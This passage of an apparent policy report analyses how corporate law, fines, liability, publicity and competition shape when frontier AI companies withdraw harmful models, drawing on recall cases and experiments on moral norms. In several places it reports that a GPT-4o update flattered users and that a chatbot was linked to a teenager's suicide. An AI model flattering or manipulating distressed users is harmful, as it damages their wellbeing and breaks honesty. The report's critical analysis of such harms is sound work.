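The limited evidence from real companies points the same way. From the 1980s, many American states passed laws that allowed or required directors to consider groups other than shareholders, mainly to protect workers when a company was sold. Spamann and Fisher cite a study by Lucian Bebchuk and two colleagues, who examined such sales in those states and found terms protecting employees in virtually none of them. Boards may have helped workers in less visible ways. Broader comparisons between states can't detect a modest effect, because Delaware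 never passed such a law and the law changed for too few companies elsewhere.

### AI companies with a public benefit purpose

Several frontier AI companies have a version of the stakeholder clause in their founding documents. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under the control of its nonprofit foundation. Elon Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024. Google and Meta are ordinary corporations.

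Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. The law doesn't rank or weight the three. A decision satisfies the duty if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it, and didn't choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve. Releasing a model that many experts consider too risky would easily pass that test if the board had read the risk report.

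The people whom a model harms can't sue under this section, because directors owe them no duty enforceable in court. Shareholders can sue if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At a private company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion of stock, and an investor with that much in the company has a financial reason not to sue it for selling too much. If the company were listed, an activist with a few million dollars of its stock could bring a case, but would still have to get past the directors' legal protection.

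Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it. Since 2020, a simple majority of the voting shares has been enough to remove the public benefit purpose, unless the charter requires more.

Companies with a public purpose present it to investors mainly as a risk to returns. Public benefit corporations that list on a stock exchange, such as the insurer Lemonade, typically warn that balancing several interests may lead to decisions that don't maximise shareholder value. Under its earlier structure, OpenAI went much further, telling investors that its duty to its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit and that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". It still had that structure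 when it launched the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. The mission's formal priority did not prevent that misjudged update, though a single case is only a small piece of evidence.

According to Fischer and colleagues, a benefit corporation's rules should let directors spend money on the public without fear of shareholders, and constrain directors who would rather not spend it. Delaware's rules do the first quite well. Warning investors also helps protect directors, because shareholders who bought after reading the warning have little reason to complain that a recall surprised them.

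Rose provides the best argument that legal form matters. If directors do nothing about a toxin because they think the law requires it, then a law that clearly permits them to act should change their votes, perhaps by a lot. This could well happen at a company like Google or Meta, if its directors think as Rose's did. It is less likely at Anthropic or OpenAI, whose leaders have talked for years about putting a mission ahead of profit and so resemble the Bonn managers, who already knew they were free to act.

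A mission as broad as benefiting humanity can also justify either delaying a model or launching it before a less careful rival does. Upjohn's directors would have had to dispute the evidence to argue that Panalba served humanity, but an AI company's directors can agree on all the facts about a model's dangers and still disagree about which choice serves the mission.

OpenAI has accepted one narrower and therefore stronger duty. As part of its 2025 reorganisation, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. The attorney general, who also supervises the nonprofit that controls the company, can enforce this commitment and has no shares to protect. The Bonn managers and most benefit corporations have no such enforcer. The commitment's weakness is that the directors will usually be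 the first to decide whether something is a safety question. Some of OpenAI's testers, for example, had described the problem with GPT-4o as one of tone.

Executive pay could undo much of this. Large companies now tie executives' pay heavily to the share price, and Spamann and Fisher explain the danger with a standard result in economics. If a job has several important parts and only one is easy to measure, strong rewards for that part lead people to neglect the others. An AI company gets a new valuation at every funding round, but nobody has a comparable number for harm avoided. An executive with most of his wealth in the company's shares is in much the same position as a Bonn manager hoping to be rehired.

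Comparing benefit corporations with their rivals won't show how much the legal form matters, because founders who worry about AI are more likely to choose it. If Anthropic turns out to be more careful than Meta, its charter may have had nothing to do with it. A better test is whether one company decides differently after its duty changes while its people and incentives stay the same. OpenAI's reorganisation is the closest case. The prediction is that a public benefit purpose will change release decisions little unless pay, hiring or enforcement change too.

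## Revenue, penalties and the timing of recalls

A company with a dangerous product usually keeps selling it by putting off the recall month after month, waiting for more data, a better fix or a quieter moment. A delay that earns money can tempt even directors who accept a duty to customers, and the size of the temptation is fairly easy to express as a formula.

### What a delay earns and costs

In purely financial terms, waiting pays while

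*m × T > F + L + R*

Here *T* is the length of the delay in months, and *m* is the monthly margin, the product's revenue less the cost of making and selling it. Only sales that the company would lose by withdrawing the product count towards *m*, so a customer who would switch to another of its products hardly matters. *F* is the fines that the delay adds, *L* is the added cost of lawsuits, and *R* is the future profit the company loses because people stop trusting it. *F*, *L* and *R* are expected costs, each an amount multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

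Suppose a product earns $10 million a month, so delaying its recall by six months would bring in $60 million. If outsiders learn about the delay, the company will pay a $20 million fine and $20 million to settle lawsuits, and will lose $60 million in future profit. At a 50% chance of exposure, the expected cost is $50 million, so the delay is profitable. It becomes unprofitable once the chance passes 60%. At a 50% chance, doubling the fine would only bring the company to the break-even point. Publicity is a stronger deterrent because a higher chance of exposure raises the expected cost of all three losses.

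Injuries affect this calculation only if the injured people can make the company pay. Armstrong's Panalba text almost entirely removed *L* and *R*. Real managers may never do this calculation (the Pinto recall group didn't), but they still feel the same pressures through sales targets, legal advice and the share price.

A recall also costs money. Postponing it saves little if the company will have to hold one eventually, but could save the whole amount if the company may never have to. *Before It's Too Late* is a mathematical model of recall timing for products that sell for many years, tested on data from the car industry. A profit-maximising manufacturer in the model considers a delay when it notices the defect early, when its margin is high relative to the cost of a recall, and when media coverage of the recall would do more damage to sales. It also puts less effort into investigating,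 especially if the defect is more likely to lead to a recall. Some dictators avoided discomfort by not clicking the button to learn what their choice cost someone else, but a company that doesn't investigate can save money as well.

Coverage of the harm therefore gives executives a reason to recall a product sooner, but the prospect of coverage of the recall itself gives them a reason to wait.

### Tylenol and Vioxx

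Beginning in late September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol, a painkiller made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Someone had put cyanide into the capsules. The poisoned bottles had come from more than one factory, so investigators concluded that the poisoner had tampered with them in shops. Police never solved the murders.

The company first recalled the batches involved, then on 5 October recalled Tylenol capsules nationwide, about 31 million bottles with a retail value of more than $100 million. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from about 35% to about 8%. In November the company brought the capsules back in triple-sealed packs, and within about a year it had regained most of the lost share. After another woman died from poisoned capsules in New York State in 1986, it stopped selling non-prescription capsules altogether.

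A board that cared only about money would probably also have recalled Tylenol. By 5 October the whole country knew about the deaths, and frightened customers had stopped buying the capsules, so Johnson & Johnson had little profit left to protect. One more death could have destroyed the brand, and because the poison came from outside the company, a recall admitted no fault. Business schools usually teach the case as a lesson in values, and the company's leaders credited its credo, which puts patients ahead of shareholders. The credo may well have helped them move quickly.

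The same subsidiary, under the same credo, behaved differently when the public wasn't watching. In 2009 it sent contractors into shops to buy up packets of Motrin, another painkiller, because some of the tablets didn't dissolve properly. The contractors had instructions to act like ordinary customers and not to mention a recall. This defect was minor, and a formal recall followed.

The harm from Vioxx, a prescription painkiller that Merck introduced in 1999, was hard to see. In March 2000 Merck received the results of a trial in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Those on Vioxx had at least four times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts, and the trial couldn't settle whether this was true because nobody in it took a placebo. In September 2001 the FDA warned Merck that it was playing down the heart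 findings in its marketing, and in April 2002 Merck added them to the label. Vioxx sales continued at about $2.5 billion a year. In September 2004 a second trial, which compared Vioxx with a placebo, showed roughly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among people taking Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug within about a week.

Merck sold roughly $10 billion of Vioxx between the first trial and the withdrawal. It later paid $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 lawsuits, $950 million to the government over its marketing and $830 million to shareholders who said it had misled them. These settlements, reached between three and twelve years after the withdrawal, total $6.6 billion, and Merck also had more than $1 billion in legal costs. A patented pill costs little to make, though Merck also spent heavily on advertising this one. Merck may have roughly broken even on the delay,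 and could even have made money. Its shares lost about $27 billion in value on the day of the withdrawal, but much of that was future Vioxx sales, which an earlier withdrawal would have ended too.

None of this proves that anyone at Merck made that calculation. A scientist could have sincerely defended Vioxx in 2000, whereas nobody who had read Upjohn's own pneumonia trial could have sincerely defended Panalba, and Merck itself paid for the trial that led to Vioxx's withdrawal. But the case does show how little financial pressure a company can face to withdraw a product when its harm is hard to see. A heart attack caused by Vioxx looked like any other heart attack, so few patients knew they had a reason to sue until Merck withdrew the drug, which brought on most of the lawsuits.

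### Studies of many recalls

Two famous cases can illustrate almost any theory, so larger samples are better evidence. Li, Bapuji and colleagues, in *A cross-disciplinary review of product recall research*, gathered 168 studies, many of which cover every recall in an industry over several years, including hundreds that no newspaper reported. These studies don't include defects that never led to a recall.

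Stock options let an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, so he gains if the price rises and loses nothing if it falls. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame tracked 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the FDA from 2004 to 2011. Companies that paid a larger share of the chief executive's salary package in options over two years were more likely to have a recall in the following year (Gilroy 2015, *Throwing caution to the wind*). According to a press report quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016), raising that share from 25% to 75% raised the probability of a recall by 35%. This is presumably a relative increase, so a company with a 10% chance of a recall would go to 13.5%.

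The effect was strongest among new chief executives and almost absent among founders. This is mildly reassuring, since founders run OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Adam Wowak thinks founders may care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout, but protecting a company from scandal does little for users whose injuries don't cause a scandal.

Debt seems to have a similar effect. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt or a higher risk of financial distress were more likely to have a recall, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. To separate the effect of debt from other differences between struggling and healthy companies, they used two sudden shocks to whole industries' cash flow. Companies that had more debt falling due when the financial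 crisis began also had more recalls afterwards. Li and colleagues attribute this to managers cutting spending on quality control when they need cash. In terms of the formula, a company that may not survive the year has little reason to give up this month's margin to avoid a lawsuit five years away.

Both findings are mainly about how many defects a company lets through, and less about delays in recalling them. A high number of recalls can even be a good sign if the company admits its mistakes more often than its rivals do.

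Research on the timing of recalls comes closer to the question. This report is concerned with how long a firm takes to recall a product after learning of a defect, but outsiders rarely know when the firm learned of it, so researchers have to measure from an event on the public record. Studies also define speed differently. For example, *Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025) distinguishes being the first in an industry to recall from the time a carmaker takes to tell owners that a repair is ready.

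*Safety hazard and time to recall* (Hora, Bapuji and Roth, 2011) examines more than 500 US toy recalls. According to a summary from Georgia Tech, companies recalled toys with manufacturing defects, such as lead in the paint, much sooner than toys with design defects, such as magnets that came loose. A company can blame a factory for a manufacturing defect, which affects some batches, but a design defect is in every unit and results from the company's own choice. Most harmful behaviour in AI models is like a design defect, since every user gets the same trained model.

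Managers may also delay a recall because they don't know why a product is failing. Today's Medical Developments (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers at Indiana University and the University of Minnesota asked working managers from medical device companies to make recall decisions. Some hesitated until they understood the root cause, because knowing it can make a recall cheaper. This habit would be dangerous at an AI company, where engineers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does. OpenAI removed the flattering version of GPT-4o without waiting for an explanation, but it had an earlier version ready to restore, an option that heart valve makers don't have.

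### Whether investors reward speed

The clearest test of recall delays comes from the car industry. In a 2017 article, Meike Eilert and three colleagues found that carmakers took longer to recall vehicles with more severe defects, even though those defects call for faster recalls. Li and colleagues attribute this to fear for the company's reputation. On average, delaying a recall hurt the company's stock price.

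But Chen and colleagues found in 2009 that investors punished companies more for preventive recalls of consumer products than for recalls after an incident. Investors seem to have taken a preventive recall as a sign that something worse was coming. Companies also lost more share value when they offered full refunds than when they offered repairs.

These results can be reconciled. Carmakers in Eilert's study were often dealing with a problem that drivers and the regulator already knew about, so investors took a delay as a sign that the company was unwilling or unable to fix it. With a preventive recall, investors learn of a danger they hadn't heard of. If this is right, investors reward a quick recall once a harm is public but punish a company for disclosing a harm before then. A director who follows the share price would therefore wait until the news was about to break, then act quickly.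 I have only moderate confidence in this because the two studies cover different industries and define a good recall differently.

Astvansh, Wang and Shi (2022) tested the effect of publicity directly in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* and found that more news about a carmaker's safety problems led it to recall more vehicles voluntarily. They matched news reports about vehicle safety with the recalls of 22 carmakers in the United States between June 2009 and December 2020. They called a recall voluntary if the regulator had not opened an investigation first, which was true of 2,122 of the 2,501 recalls.

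The effect of news volume on recalls depended on the tone of the coverage. When coverage was at the negative end of the range, going from a low to a high volume of news (the 25th to the 75th percentile) raised the number of vehicles recalled by 76% of its average. When coverage was least negative, the same change lowered it by 41%. Carmakers with good ratings in the press responded somewhat less than those with poor ones. News affected only recalls for life-threatening defects, and had no effect on recalls that followed a regulator's investigation.

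Recalls also produce news, which could have created the pattern by itself. To address this, Astvansh and colleagues used coverage of other companies' social and environmental risks to isolate changes in the news that a carmaker hadn't caused, and they got similar results with a second statistical method. But they measured how many vehicles companies recalled, not how soon companies acted after learning of a defect, so the link with delay is an inference.

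The researchers also found that articles mainly about lawsuits and liability had no detectable effect on recalls, which is a reason to doubt that the threat of being sued prompts recalls as well as bad press does. Articles that dwelt on profits and sales seemed to reduce recalls in the following month, although the evidence for this is weak. The researchers suspect that such articles remind managers what a recall costs.

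### Fines under AI laws

Some governments have now set fines for certain kinds of misconduct by frontier AI companies. OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects recent revenue over a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *Fortune*. That is about $137 million a day, or $95,000 a minute. The table compares the largest fines with this revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine | Equivalent in OpenAI's revenue |
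|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 10.5 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | 11 days |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | 7% of worldwide turnover, or €35 million if higher | 26 days |

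Under the Californian law (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a large developer can face the fine for failing to publish a required document, making false statements, not reporting a serious incident or breaking its own safety framework, but not for releasing a harmful model as such. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Fines for several violations could add up, but OpenAI would need about 137 violations to lose a day's revenue.

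The law's threshold for a catastrophic risk is close to OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, so it also leaves out slow, scattered harm like Panalba's.

Legislators had considered much larger sums. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set the maximum penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and at 30% for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 once had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

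Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York legislators likewise cut the maximum fines, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, also sets a fine of $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement, an amount OpenAI takes in in less than a second.

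Europe's percentage fines look far more serious, but they are based on revenue in the preceding financial year, and AI companies grow fast. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, a 3% fine would be $390 million, or less than three days of revenue at the current pace. The European Commission's *Article 101* covers providers of general-purpose models that break the rules intentionally or negligently, or that don't supply information the Commission asks for. The higher rate, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, is for practices the act bans outright, including some kinds of manipulation that cause significant harm.

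Comparing fines with total revenue exaggerates how tempting a delay is. Revenue isn't profit, and OpenAI still spends more than it takes in, much of it on computing. A single defect also rarely threatens all of a company's revenue. When OpenAI restored an older version of GPT-4o, for example, its subscribers kept paying. Suppose that withdrawing a model or feature would cost OpenAI 1% of its revenue, half of which is margin. The company would lose about $685,000 of margin a day, so a $1 million fine would equal the margin it kept by delaying the withdrawal for a day and a half. A fine of 3% of 2025 revenue, the European maximum, would equal the margin from about 19 months of delay. On these assumptions, the European maximum could deter a long delay if OpenAI thought the Commission was likely to impose it. The American fines would still not deter a delay of one week.

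Small fines can have a larger effect than their size suggests if they bring publicity. GM paid its regulator $35 million for the ignition switch delay, the most the law then allowed, and far more in the lawsuits and criminal case that followed. SB 53 isn't well designed to bring publicity. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. There are sensible reasons for secrecy, including not giving attackers useful information, but it means that a report to the state hardly changes what customers know.

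The power to stop sales matters more than the power to fine, because stopping sales ends the profit a company makes by waiting. The FDA had this power over Panalba because it could stop certifying the drug, and under the AI Act the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws, so it could remove the fines in California and New York.

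### Whether product liability reaches chatbots

Lawsuits have no such maximum. In most American states, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes even if it took reasonable care, a rule known as strict product liability. Someone harmed by a service or by published words normally has to prove carelessness, and the constitutional protection of speech may block the claim. An AI developer's liability therefore depends heavily on whether a chatbot counts as a product.

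The older cases were discouraging for plaintiffs. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. A chatbot resembles both, since people use it as a tool and its output is mostly words.

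The first important ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with one. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and she allowed the claims against Google, which the mother said had contributed to the technology.

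That line between design and ideas will be hard to draw. A missing age check is clearly design. A model that flatters a distressed user does so through words, but it learned to flatter through training that the company chose. A court could reasonably treat the flattery as either design or ideas.

The *Garcia* ruling decided only that the case could continue, which is less than the headlines suggested. It came from a trial judge, so it doesn't bind other courts. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Families suing OpenAI in California have since pleaded product liability too.

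The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, and the injuries covered include medically recognised psychological harm. If the technology is too complex for the person to prove a defect, a court can in some circumstances presume one.

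Even an uncertain legal claim can make waiting more expensive, because once a judge lets a case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages that may show when staff first raised the problem. A family's lawyer exposed GM's switch this way after the regulator had missed it for years. A company that expects such a search has a reason to act soon after the first warning, but also a reason to write fewer warnings down, as GM's staff did.

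### Claimants, subscribers and fines

The Vioxx settlement covered about 47,000 people and came to roughly $100,000 each. At that rate, payments to ten claimants would equal California's maximum fine of $1 million, and payments to 15,000 would equal 3% of $50 billion. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so a company would also lose $1 million if about 4,200 people cancelled for a year. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, a week of bad press could easily cause that many cancellations.

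Customers are an unreliable safeguard, though, because people sometimes like products that harm them. Doctors wanted to keep Panalba, and users of the flattering version of GPT-4o came back more often. In such cases *R* starts out negative, and waiting gains the company customers until someone publicly explains the harm. Business customers could react sooner because they may have their own compliance departments.

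Of the three pressures, bad publicity has the strongest evidence, from the carmakers and Tylenol. The evidence on lawsuits is mixed. Vioxx stayed on sale for years before many people sued, and liability news didn't move the carmakers, but the sums can be enormous once claimants know whom to sue. Lost customers are a strong pressure only if customers can see the harm. All three are stronger pressures than a fine worth ten minutes of revenue. The prediction is that frontier AI companies will withdraw or restrict a harmful model sooner when waiting risks bad publicity, lawsuits or lost customers than when it risks only a statutory fine.

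## Rival companies and the argument that someone else will do it

A company that withdraws a profitable product usually loses some customers to a rival. Its managers know this, and may reason that the harm will happen anyway, so the company might as well keep the sales. Economists call this argument, "if I don't do it, someone else will", the replacement excuse. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports that Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 both defended British arms sales by arguing that another country would supply the weapons if Britain stopped.

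### When the argument is sound

The name "excuse" prejudges the matter a little, because the argument is sometimes correct. Suppose a product does an amount of harm *H* each month. If the company withdraws it, a share *s* of the customers move to a rival's product, which does *k* times as much harm per customer. The withdrawal then prevents

*H × (1 − s × k)*

Upjohn's rivals sold safe substitutes for Panalba, so withdrawing the drug would have prevented nearly all the harm. If 90% of an AI model's users would move to an equally harmful rival model, withdrawing the original would prevent only 10% of the harm. If the rival model were instead 20% more harmful, withdrawal would increase total harm by 8%.

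The value of *k* depends on the kind of harm. Some harms come from a fault in one model. In April 2025, a user who left the flattering version of GPT-4o would probably have found a less flattering chatbot elsewhere, so OpenAI could not have excused that update by arguing that someone else would do it. Other harms come from a model's abilities. A model that can find security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, who will use whichever capable model is available. For these harms, the excuse is strong if several companies sell similar models, but worthless to a company whose model is ahead of the rest, at least until the others catch up.

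The formula also leaves out how rivals respond. Anthropic argues in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. People who favour withholding models reply that the leading companies already set the pace, so each release makes the others hurry. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Rivals can also train models on a released model's answers. If this is right, a leader that withholds a model slows the whole field somewhat, and the benefit of withholding it is larger than the formula gives.

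Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Waiting may have delayed the rush among AI companies by some months, but Anthropic lost the chance to be first. Nobody knows what an earlier release of Claude would have set off, so people on both sides of the argument can cite the episode.

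The excuse can also become true because companies act on it. If four companies would each rather hold back but expect the other three to release, all four release, and each can then point to the others as proof that it was right. Whether an agreement would help depends on what the companies want. Companies that prefer to hold back as long as everyone else does need only reliable information about one another, but a company that would rather release while the others hold back will do so unless it faces a penalty.

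Some philosophers reject the argument that someone else will do it even when refusing would lead to a worse outcome. Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more zealously. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because a person is responsible for his own projects in a way that he isn't for other people's. A careful AI company that builds dangerous models so that a careless one won't lead the field is in much the same position as George would be if he took the job.

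### Mice, leprosy and market bargaining

Armin Falk and Nora Szech published the best-known experiment on markets and morals in *Science* in 2013. They offered people in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a laboratory mouse. The mice were surplus animals that would otherwise have been killed, and the researchers bought and cared for the ones that participants saved. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46% took the money. In a market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72% of the 36 sellers accepted €10 or less at least once. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

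Their two groups differed in more than whether they traded in a market, because the people deciding alone chose once and the traders had ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effects of the market and of repetition in an experiment in Zurich. Participants could take a share of 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters give 60 francs to a charity, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The table shows the percentage who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

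| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41 | 69 |
| Bargaining with a partner | 42 | 75 |

Bartling and colleagues reproduced Falk and Szech's result almost exactly (41% against 75%), but repetition explains nearly all of the gap. Bargaining made no detectable difference when the number of rounds was the same.

Part of the effect of repetition arises because both teams classified people by the lowest price they accepted in any round, so ten rounds gave each person ten chances to give way. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's typical price instead, the figure for ten rounds fell to 57%, which is still above 41%. About 60% of those who decided alone for ten rounds changed their price at least once, and these people account for the whole increase. They may have felt that one generous choice entitled them to a selfish one. An AI company also makes release decisions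 repeatedly, and it can do serious damage by giving way once.

Neither experiment really tests the argument that someone else will do it, because either bargainer could save the mouse or the donation by refusing to deal, and nobody was waiting to take their place.

### Markets in which anyone can be replaced

Ziegler and colleagues included that missing feature in an experiment at the University of Amsterdam. In each market, five buyers and five sellers traded anonymously, and every unit they traded cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. Early trades gave a buyer and a seller up to €3.80 to share, more than the donation they cancelled. The gain then shrank step by step to €0.20, but each trade still cancelled €1.50 in donations.

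The researchers ran three kinds of market with 100 people in each. In two of them, each person could trade at most one unit or at most three, so a seller who refused reduced the number of units the market could trade. In the unrestricted market, any seller could supply all 15 units, so the other four sellers could make up for one who refused. The share of participants who tried to trade for tiny gains was 16% with one unit each, 32% with up to three, and 83% in the unrestricted market, where total trade was statistically indistinguishable from what purely selfish traders would produce. The ease of replacing people therefore removed their restraint, since much of it remained in the market with many units but a limit on each trader.

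To check whether a few unscrupulous traders had produced the total by doing most of the trading, the researchers formed groups of people who had all put a middling value on the donations. These groups traded just as much. In a further test, the researchers told some traders that most people in an earlier session had been active at the same point, and told others that nobody had. Those told that most people had been active traded more, so the most likely cause is the excuse that someone else would make the trade anyway.

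The traders knew that trading violated a social norm. When asked what most people would consider appropriate, participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three markets.

This seems to contradict an experiment by two of the Zurich researchers. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) tested whether people justify selfish choices with the excuse that someone else will make them anyway. The results fit the idea that a clear social norm limits the excuse's effect. The abstract of the 2017 version said much more firmly that people did not use the excuse where a norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to act selfishly where no norm existed and someone else could act instead. The published wording is safer to rely on.

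### Why a norm might hold in one case and fail in another

The number of possible replacements may explain a good deal. Suppose a norm is strong enough that each person would refuse 70% of the time. Someone with one potential replacement then has a 70% chance that his own refusal will stop the harm. A seller with four potential replacements has only a 24% chance, because all four would have to refuse (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The same norm would therefore give the seller a much weaker reason to hold back.

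Anonymity also matters. Ziegler's traders could break the norm without anyone learning who they were, so disapproval had no consequence for them beyond their own discomfort. They also faced the same temptation repeatedly and could watch others give in to it.

Hearing that someone else will do it anyway may weaken the norm against doing it. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, analysed the choices of 2,369 people in Germany, such as whether to fly from Munich to Paris or take a train that cost €25 more but emitted far less carbon dioxide. The researchers carried out some of the choices for real, as a cash payment or a donation to a climate charity. Some participants read only that seats were still available on both. Others also read that the flight would leave anyway and someone else might take the seat. In the preliminary results, the extra information led to more selfish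 choices, especially about travel and clothing, and made people think that selfish choices were more common and more acceptable.

Telling people that the seat might otherwise stay empty and go to waste worked even better. Managers with a finished AI model, trained at enormous expense and sitting unused, could find a similar argument about waste very persuasive.

No experiment has yet varied both the number of replacements and the visibility of the choice within the same task, which would be needed to settle the disagreement. AI companies share features with both experiments. Only a handful of companies can replace one another at the frontier, and everyone can see which one released a model, which are conditions under which a norm can affect behavior. But customers can switch in minutes, and one willing rival is enough to supply them.

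### What the companies have written about rivals

In December 2023, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), which set limits that did not depend on what other companies did. The company would deploy only models whose risk it rated medium or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing any model it rated above high.

In the April 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI added a clause about competitors, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI listed four conditions in its announcement of the update. The company must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly admit the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework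 singled out this clause.

The conditions are stricter than the headline suggests. The public admission is the most useful because it gives outsiders a chance to object. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. A company could also satisfy the last two while safety declined across the whole industry, with each firm staying slightly safer than the worst.

Anthropic has moved further from its original commitment. In 2023 it promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, except in extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. PC Gamer quoted the promise when the company dropped it. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would add little to the risk. It would then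 have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had expressed similar doubts about whether any company could slow down alone.

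Anthropic's remaining promises about rivals, which the July 2026 version keeps, apply to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
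- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their protection, and will delay until it can.

Anthropic's third promise is to make a significant effort to match a single better safeguard that a rival has introduced, if Anthropic could copy it at similar cost. It won't necessarily delay anything.

These commitments work in the opposite direction from OpenAI's clause, which allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival is careless. Anthropic must raise its own if its rivals are careful or far behind. The promise about being in the lead makes sense under the formula, since a company that nobody can replace can't excuse a release by saying that someone else would do it. But both promises to delay depend on evidence that will rarely exist. Anthropic would have to know what its competitors were about to build, and one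 careless competitor would free it from the promise to match the others.

Neither delay applies in the ordinary situation, where several companies have similar models and at least one is careless. Anthropic added in April that it would still "strongly consider" pausing. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses most of the directors, must explicitly approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it themselves.

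Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. Anthropic argues that an unconditional promise to pause would have been harmful to carry out and was therefore not credible. That may be true, but the company had received credit for the promise for more than two years and withdrew it as the thresholds got closer. The experiment in which people predicted their own decisions on Panalba gives some reason to expect this sort of change.

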